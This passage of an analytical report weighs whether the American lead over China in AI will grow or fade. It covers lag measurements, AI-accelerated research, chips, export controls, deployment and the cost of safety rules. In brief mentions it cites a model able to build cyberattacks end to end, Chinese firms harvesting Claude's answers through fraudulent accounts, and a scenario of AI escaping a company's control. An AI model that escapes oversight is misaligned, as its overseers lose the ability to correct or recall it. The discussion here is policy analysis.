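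Those who expect explosive growth reply that weak links matter less if AI keeps removing them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors, where advances in one help the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth explode within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI that learns from data, even where tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Data from one task can help automate related ones, and data does not wear out as machines do.

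The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth accelerates once the vast majority of weak links are gone. The two sides disagree mostly about how long that will take and whether a few tasks will never be automated.

Better software alone may not let one country outgrow the rest of the world. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing models of AI and growth, find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives odds of about 50 percent that better software could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, 65 percent for better chip designs, and 80 percent for building more chips. These odds are judgements about AI progress, not economic growth, but they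 suggest that a leading country should be more confident of a runaway lead if it can also build hardware.

Even the software estimate may be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9 in three fields of AI, all above 1, the threshold for acceleration. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that many AI researchers working at once may achieve less than the simple model implies, because some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

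Explosive growth would also be uneven at first. *Data-Driven Automation* describes how AI can quickly take over a group of closely related tasks while people still do most of the work elsewhere. If software and finance were automated years before construction and manufacturing, the country with the best AI would depend heavily on the countries that had the factories. China's large manufacturing base could then benefit it more than a few months' lead in AI would benefit the United States.

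## What measurements of AI competition show

In Davidson's scenarios, Chinese AI is about six months behind American AI. Most measurements from 2026 show a gap of three to eight months, with no clear trend since 2024. Researchers know much less about the feedback loops that could widen the gap, and very little about which country benefits more from using AI.

### How many months behind

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so the comparison is a rough proxy for how China and the United States compare.

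*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor had a score of 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

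Such a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. Comparing models on their release dates removes this effect, and Raschka's figures then show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

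OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, 130 days before DeepSeek released R1. R1 therefore narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models less than the reaction to it suggested.

Other organisations have measured the lag with different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. It also has a separate index for cybersecurity, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, as The Decoder reports.

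| Measurement | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed, general capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed, general capability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open-weight and closed, general capability | 3 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
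| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American, general capability | 7 months on average |

In the last of these comparisons, the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

Measurements differ on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. CAISI concluded that it was, but The Decoder says that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. AISI found that the gap was narrowing in cybersecurity, where the lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

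A single case fits the middle of the cybersecurity range. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported strong abilities of the same kind in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic had restricted access to its model partly to give defenders a head start, which lasted about five months.

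### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly judges closed models to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Public tests therefore probably make the followers look closer than they are.

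How far open-weight models appear to lag depends on which tests are used. Raschka's index implies that Llama 3.1 405B was about level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 71 days earlier. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, combined four tests and scored Llama at 86 and GPT-4o at 95.5. By that measure, no open-weight model roughly matched GPT-4o until December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1.

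Companies also have models they have not released. Comparisons of public models date each model from its release to customers, which may be months after the developer first had it. This delay matters most for AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as quoted by Business Today (2026), reached the much more dramatic conclusion that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. The 2025 edition compared the two countries on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for one of two anonymous answers and the votes determine chess-style ratings. If the 2026 figure uses the same kind of rating, 2.7 percent of a score near 1,500 is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. Such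 votes measure how well people like a model's answers, not whether it can complete a long programming job.

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7 percent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures match differences in test scores reported in the 2025 edition of the Index, so the 2.7 percent may be measured on a different scale.

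Extrapolating from such charts is also risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin, the founder of an AI company, predicted that a frontier open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that same date. In a wider comparison across 18 tests, Dborin had found a constant lag of just under five months.

### When a steady lag means a growing gap

As with Amodei's training costs, a lag that stays constant in months becomes a larger gap when progress speeds up. A capability measure from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, shows how much larger. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people a known amount of time. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In early 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities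 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the best public models could complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Leader's time horizon, relative to a follower four months behind |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 times |

The middle row is close to an estimate in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models' time horizons were 1.74 times as long. Open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, so the open models would have caught up in about 11 months if both trends had continued. But the newer doubling time for all public models is shorter than either, and Kimi K3.1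 Pro's lag in December suggests that closed models have sped up too.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives both the lag and the size of the gap, measured on another scale. Between its reports of October 2025 and May 2026, the average lag rose from three months to four, and the gap rose from about 7 index points to 8. Taken literally, that increase in the gap over seven months is a λ of about +0.2, well inside Sytsma's range for technology. But the figures are rounded averages over different periods, and one point of rounding could account for the whole increase.

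By the same arithmetic, a country four months behind has 0.7 percent less income than the leader if both economies grow by 2 percent a year, and about 8 percent less if they grow by 30 percent. No major economy is growing nearly that fast, so a constant lag in AI should so far have produced only a small gap in income.

A longer time horizon also has no value for a task that both models can already do. Mozilla notes that for tasks under eight hours, a company could use either an open or a closed model. The American lead is therefore worth most to customers with long and difficult tasks, including the AI companies.

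### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's AI agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

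These figures do not show that research has become twice as fast. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over to agents, and OpenAI warned that it could not separate this effect from that of better models. In its earlier report, from September, OpenAI also expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that AI leads, meaning that AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure.

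The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that Anthropic's models gained points on a capability index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

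*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. But this was not an experiment, so other changes at Anthropic could account for part of the result. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

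By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

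Both statements may be true. AI could do an important share of the work without making the whole process faster, for example if researchers spend more time waiting for computing power. Developers could also release models more often without improving them faster. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it was a formal assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

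*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports a separate test by Epoch AI, whose early results also suggest that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. AI can therefore be a strong assistant to researchers, and may have nearly doubled the pace at one company, without being able to replace them.

Even a real doubling at Anthropic would not establish that λ is positive for the American lead, because Chinese researchers also have AI agents. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, they can use a model about as good as the one American customers had three months earlier. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up.

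The amount of AI that researchers can run may matter more than a few months' difference in its quality. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 250 working days would use $600 million worth a year, most of it for time on chips. A Chinese laboratory with equally good agents but far fewer chips would get less help from them.

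### Chips and the money to buy them

The American lead is much larger in hardware than in capability. The United States had 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the White House's partial data, and China had about 15 percent in a similar count of large computing clusters by Epoch AI in 2025. Together, these figures would put the United States ahead by five to one. Parrack estimated a lead of nine to one. These ratios correspond to a Δh between 1.6 and 2.2 in Sytsma's model.

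The gap in investment is larger still. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web. That is about 0.9 percent of American GDP and less than 0.1 percent of Chinese GDP. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out much of what the Chinese state and large companies spend. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend $53 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years.

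Spending on data centres shows the same imbalance. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to make around $650 billion in capital investments that year, roughly 2 percent of American GDP. That is already well within the range in Sytsma's simulations, though some of the money was for other purposes or for sites abroad.

In Sytsma's model, a country buys more hardware because AI has made it richer. The United States' present lead in hardware comes instead from companies spending their profits from advertising, software and online shops, along with money from investors who expect AI to become profitable later. The hardware gap can therefore keep growing for some years even if AI adds little to national income, but it could shrink quickly if investors lost confidence.

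The supply of chips limits both the United States and China. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the specialized memory those chips need. China has plenty of electricity and can build quickly, but its chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. In 2025, a senior US export official estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

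Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would supply 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The natural logarithm of the ratio of Nvidia's computing power to Huawei's would therefore grow by about 0.46 a year. The forecast leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle, and it would be wrong if Chinese factories improved faster than he expected. But it suggests that hardware is the one layer in which the American lead is clearly growing, even though Sytsma's range for λh is entirely negative.

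### What export controls have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose connections to other chips were slow enough to comply with the rules, but the government banned its sale to China too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 was built, on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the controls failed, because the company could legally buy those chips for most of 2023.

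Chinese companies say the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem for his company but the ban on advanced chips was. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Experience with domestic chips may eventually help Chinese companies overtake their rivals, but in this case trying to use them delayed DeepSeek.

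China's capability lag is the best evidence against the view that computing power decides who has the best models. If it did, four years of export controls and a growing American hardware advantage should have widened the lag, but measured in months, it has not grown. Interconnects calls it surprising that the best closed models have not increased their lead over the open ones, given the difference in computing power for training and research.

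Imitation, including training on American models' answers, probably explains part of this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody outside those companies knows how much the exchanges improved their models.

Leaks in the controls are another explanation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The policy has changed repeatedly, too. The US government stopped sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December announced that it would permit sales of the much stronger H200 in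 return for a share of the revenue.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent and that the controls had given local competitors the talent and motivation to replace it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing the controls because they reduce its sales, just as Anthropic has one in supporting them because they weaken its rivals. But the fall in market share is a fact about sales, and it supports the earlier argument that a ban protects a follower's industry.

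China's steady lag could mean that computing power matters less than supporters of chip controls believe, or that China would have caught up completely without the controls. The lag alone can't show which is true, because nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited access to chips. Timing gives the second explanation some support. Data centres take years to plan and build, so the models of 2024 and 2025 were trained on chips that companies had bought before the stricter rules took full effect.

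The controls may also limit how widely AI is used more than how capable the best models are. A company can train one good model with a limited number of chips by choosing its experiments carefully, but serving each additional customer takes more computing power. If so, a chip shortage would first appear as slower service, higher prices or limits on customers, which tests of the best models don't measure.

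### Which countries use AI most

China's government appears to care more about getting AI widely used than about having the best model. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan says Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and public services, and are not trying to build AGI. A plan from August 2025 calls for AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent of their potential users by 2027.

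International surveys cannot yet show whether China is ahead. Anthropic's Economic Index measures use of Claude per person. In September 2025, it reported that a country with 1 percent higher income per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more. By that estimate, a country with twice the income per person uses it about 60 percent more. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the index cannot be used to compare China with the United States.

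Microsoft estimates how many people use any generative AI product from data its software collects. For the second half of 2025, it ranked the United Arab Emirates first, with 64 percent of people using one, and the United States 24th, with 28 percent. China's official internet survey counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. The American and Chinese figures don't establish that China is ahead, because one comes from computer data and the other from a survey. Neither figure separates use in production from other uses.

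According to Microsoft, AI use rose from 22.9 to 24.7 percent in richer countries and from 13.1 to 14.1 percent in poorer ones between the first and second halves of 2025. Microsoft described this as a widening divide because the difference grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. But the ratio between the groups stayed at 1.75, which corresponds to a λ of zero. Six months is a short period, but so far the gap shows no sign of closing as quickly as the smartphone gap did.

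Surveys of companies measure the use of AI in production more directly. Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The figure was 42 percent in Denmark and 5 percent in Romania, although both countries had access to the same models under the same EU laws. The US Census Bureau found that about 10 percent of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2025. Its survey excluded other uses of AI and included the smallest firms, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the United States was behind.

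The AI Index finds that China installs nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. China also has roughly eight times as many factory workers, so the two countries install robots at about the same rate per worker. That rate is still impressive for China, where wages are much lower.

A country can also use AI that its rivals developed. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service because they were good, fast and cheap. In the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models handled an average of 13 percent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, and almost 30 percent in some weeks. Developers who use OpenRouter switch between models more readily than most companies do, so the Chinese models' share of AI use in the United States was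 probably lower.

Much of the appeal of open-weight models is their lower price. In September 2026, the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much, according to Mozilla. Interconnects expects companies to increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, where a slightly better model adds little.

Which country develops a model may matter little for deployment. A company in the United States, Brazil or Germany that downloads Alibaba's Qwen gets the productivity gain, and Alibaba cannot take the model back. Open-weight models limit the leader's advantage everywhere, including in countries that take no part in the competition.

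### Whether use improves the models

The development flywheel in Sytsma's model requires developers to learn from deployment. The programming tool Cursor is a rare case where this learning has been measured. Its makers used data on which suggestions programmers accepted to retrain the model that suggests their next edit, and released new versions several times a day. In September 2025, they reported that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28 percent more often.

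So β is above zero in at least one product. Cursor had unusually good conditions for learning from users, because a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, while a hospital may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right. Interconnects raises the possibility that closed laboratories could gain a clear advantage over open models by training directly on users' feedback.

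If Lambert is right, giving models away has a disadvantage that estimates of the lag in months do not yet reflect. Open weights spread deployment, but Moonshot learns little when an American company runs Kimi on its own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic see how customers use their systems, subject to privacy rules and contracts. Chinese companies with large online services, such as Alibaba, also get feedback from those services.

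### Which gaps are growing

The layers are moving in different directions.

| Layer | American lead over China | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability, in months | Steady | Fairly good |
| Frontier capability, in length of task | Probably growing | Moderate |
| Computing power | Growing | Moderate, partly a forecast |
| Speed-up of research by AI | Unknown | Figures from American companies only |
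| Deployment | Unknown, and China may be ahead | Weak |

The first three rows are an odd combination. If hardware drove capability as strongly as either Anthropic or Parrack suggests, a growing lead in computing power should eventually lengthen the lag. Imitation may be cancelling out this effect, in which case the lag depends on how much American companies publish and how well they protect their models. Or the effect may appear only when the data centres that American companies began building in 2025 and 2026 start operating.

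METR's study of Anthropic has no Chinese counterpart, so the difference between the American and Chinese research speed-ups, which determines the sign of λx, remains unmeasured. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has proposed that laboratories regularly publish indicators of self-improvement. Even if every American company agreed, the indicators would show only how fast the United States was accelerating, not how fast China was.

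Estimates of β are also missing, except for isolated products like Cursor. Companies could measure it by withholding customer data from some training runs and comparing the results, and some may already have done so privately. Governments could put an identically worded question about the use of AI in production in every business survey. Without this, a country could fall behind in deployment for several years before its official statistics showed it, and by then the loss would be hard to separate from everything else that affects productivity.

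## What safety rules cost, and whether AI activity moves away

Governments have to decide how strictly to regulate AI before anyone knows whether a lead in it will grow or fade. Safety rules could reduce a country's lead by slowing the companies that obey them or by driving those companies abroad. Researchers have measured both effects in older industries. The few figures for AI suggest that the cost of a rule depends heavily on what it covers.

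### The premises behind deregulation

Abiri argues that "win first, tidy up later" makes sense only if an early lead lasts, safety rules slow companies enough to matter in the race, and reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than lightly regulated AI takes away. He rejects all three premises, but the quality of his evidence is uneven.

Abiri's case against lasting leads relies mainly on the 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. But newer measurements show Chinese models trailing by a fairly steady several months, and the gap on any test shrinks when both countries' models approach the maximum score. Abiri also writes that the weights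 of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the March 2023 news story he cites is about the first Llama. Meta published Llama 3 itself a year later.

American companies could also stay six months ahead for decades, even if Chinese companies matched each of their models, as long as they kept releasing better ones. The effect of a three-month delay in American releases would depend on how Chinese companies keep up. If they mostly copy American methods, they would have nothing new to copy for three months, and the lag would stay at six months. If they mostly make their own discoveries, the lag would shrink to three months and stay there. Measuring the lag alone cannot show which case applies.

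Abiri's best evidence on the burden of safety rules comes from regulators that became faster. In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews. The median review time then fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months in the most recent period. Britain's financial regulator lets start-ups test products under supervision, and those that took part raised 15 percent more money. These cases show that a well-funded regulator with clear deadlines works better than a slow one, but not that having a review is faster than having none.

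Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. In one survey, 57 percent of institutional investors called clear rules the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. IBM cleared data for use about 60 percent faster after adopting common standards, but it chose those standards itself. California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles helped Tesla partly because other carmakers had to buy credits from it, and most AI safety rules create no such income. Abiri accepts that bad rules are expensive, citing an estimate that the American banking reform of 2010 cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

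Europe is the usual example of a place that fell behind in AI because of regulation. Abiri follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who mostly blames shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Jason Furman, in *Regulating AI*, also points to capital markets and immigration, but adds that Europe's AI rules have slowed progress there. The only study he cites for this is about a data-protection law and dates from 2019, five years before the EU adopted its AI Act.

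The security premise is the hardest to test. Abiri expects deregulation to make propaganda and cyberattacks easier in the short run, then biological weapons, and eventually to lead to the loss of control over very capable AI. His argument is most convincing for irreversible harm, because only checks beforehand can help if an AI system escapes a company's control and cannot be recalled. But an American law does not stop a Russian agency from using a Chinese open-weight model, so national rules remove only part of each danger. Abiri also does not estimate the harm from a rival's lead, and he concedes that deregulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

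A lead can also make caution more useful. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling it to everyone immediately, and because the company was ahead of its competitors, this gave defenders a five-month head start.

### What a delay costs when leads fade or grow

Abiri treats the premises of the case for deregulation as separate conditions, so refuting any one of them is enough to defeat it. But the strategic loss from a rule depends on the burden it imposes multiplied by how long a lead lasts.

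If a delay lowers a country's income by about 9.5 percent (0.1 in natural logarithms) and leaves its rival's income unchanged, the resulting gap then shrinks or grows at the rate λ, like any other income gap.

| λ | Loss at first | After 10 years | After 20 years | Total loss, in years of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 |
| +0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 20 |

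The last column converts the losses into shares of income and adds them up, counting each year 3 percent less than the one before. By this measure, the same delay costs nearly forty times as much in the bottom row as in the top row. The bottom row assumes the gap keeps growing for many decades, which may be unrealistic.

A loss of 0.1 is also very large. A rule that delayed all of a country's economic growth for three months would cost 0.1 only if the economy were growing by about 50 percent a year. At 2 percent growth, the same delay would cost 0.005, and only a five-year delay would cost 0.1. Suppose an AI disaster would cost ten years' income. A rule that costs 0.005 is then worth having if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points when λ is −0.15, or by at least 1.7 points when λ is zero.

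Some rules cause a single delay, while others slow research every year. If each new model must be tested for a month, each arrives a month late, but the delays do not add up as long as the company works on the next model during testing. A rule that permanently occupies a tenth of the research staff, however, reduces the standing advantage s in the gap equation, so the loss never fades completely, even if λ is negative.

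### What it costs to test frontier models

In December 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. These mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

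METR and another non-profit, Apollo Research, already run similar tests. Alexander puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumes a company would spend $25 million on the same work. That is at most a thousandth of the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6, which he takes to be $25 billion to $75 billion as a guess. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for likely future demands, such as outside audits. With 2 percent spent this way, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

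His figure for training costs is probably much too high. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, puts training programmes for 2026 models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing would add $25 million, or 5 percent, to a $500 million programme, which would reduce the advantage from 10 times to 9.5 times. But companies also spend heavily on experiments and on models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. The $25 million for testing would be 0.5 percent of that.

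Delays caused by safety rules could matter more than the added expense. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By that conversion, a 2 percent rise in costs sets the United States back by three to six days, while a month's wait for approval could set it back by a month. His 2 percent estimate already includes delay, so it implies that the laws hold up a model by no more than a few days.

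In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan doubts the cost is so small. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but he thinks they slow the company by far more than 2.5 percent. He also worries that talented young researchers will avoid companies with a lot of compliance work, and that rules will accumulate, as they did in banking after 2008. He has no measurements from AI companies, though, and he says most current proposals do not yet seem to do this kind of damage.

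Alexander and Krishnan may each be right about a different kind of rule. Engineers can keep working while their company publishes a safety policy, but they have to wait for a licence if they need one to train or release a model. A company that has to postpone a release can usually still use the model for its own research, so the delay affects its customers more than its work on the next model.

Alexander thinks safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead. Requiring companies to protect model weights makes the weights harder to steal, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Modest rules now could also prevent an accident that would provoke much harsher ones. Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress does not currently seem to depend on stealing them. Protecting weights would also not stop a company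 from collecting a model's answers through fraudulent accounts.

Export policy probably matters far more than any of this. Alexander cites projections that large chip sales to China could cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from about thirtyfold to less than twofold. On a logarithmic scale, that change is more than a hundred times as large as the effect of a 2 percent rise in training costs.

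Krishnan also thinks the answer depends on how long a lead lasts. If AI is an ordinary technology, he thinks losing the race would leave the United States in a position like Europe's, which he considers bearable. If AI becomes vastly more powerful than people, he expects the loss to be permanent. The two cases differ in the same way as the top and bottom rows of the table on delay, with much higher stakes in the second case.

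### The rules in Europe, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act covers the widest range of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The EU has postponed many of the Act's heaviest obligations, which cover high-risk systems such as AI that screens job applicants. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the official standards bodies had missed two deadlines. By October 2026 these bodies had published only one of the technical standards, so companies still could not know exactly how to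 comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed what she sees as excessive demands without fixing them.

Most cost estimates for the Act date from before it passed. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. The researchers who produced that figure said it applied to high-risk systems at companies that were not already doing any of the required work. Another common estimate is €400,000 for some systems. That would be 40 percent of a €1 million project but only 0.4 percent of a €100 million one, so a fixed cost favours large companies. Furman warns that regulation can protect established firms from competition in this way.

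*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high costs and fines of up to 7 percent of revenue for the worst violations encourage companies to obey the letter of the Act while avoiding as much of it as they can. If so, compliance may cost companies less than estimated, but the public gets less protection.

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, regulate the most capable models. Their laws centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They have nothing like the EU's detailed requirements for high-risk uses. Congress may override these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would do so temporarily. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override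 them, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Using the power to block a model could cause much longer delays than the state laws do.

China had binding rules for chatbots before the EU or any American state did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass security assessments, register their algorithms and respect "core socialist values". The government dropped an earlier plan to license every service in advance. The rules exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so they barely affect a factory that uses AI on its production line.

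Abiri's evidence on China suggests that a new approval system may be slow at first even if it later runs smoothly. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Later models often passed within weeks, apparently because officials and companies had learned how to handle the process, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The six-month delay had no obvious effect on China's position, since its models were about as close to the frontier in 2026 as in 2024.

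### Could one permissive country force the others to follow?

Even if a safety rule costs little for the companies that stay, it can cost a country a great deal if others leave. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, describes an extreme case in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He imagines AI and robots that can do nearly all work and build more of themselves. If the United States refused to let companies build the factories and power plants this requires, the United Arab Emirates could become a regulatory haven and make its people a hundred times richer. Other governments would see the profits, fear the military consequences, and relax their own rules.

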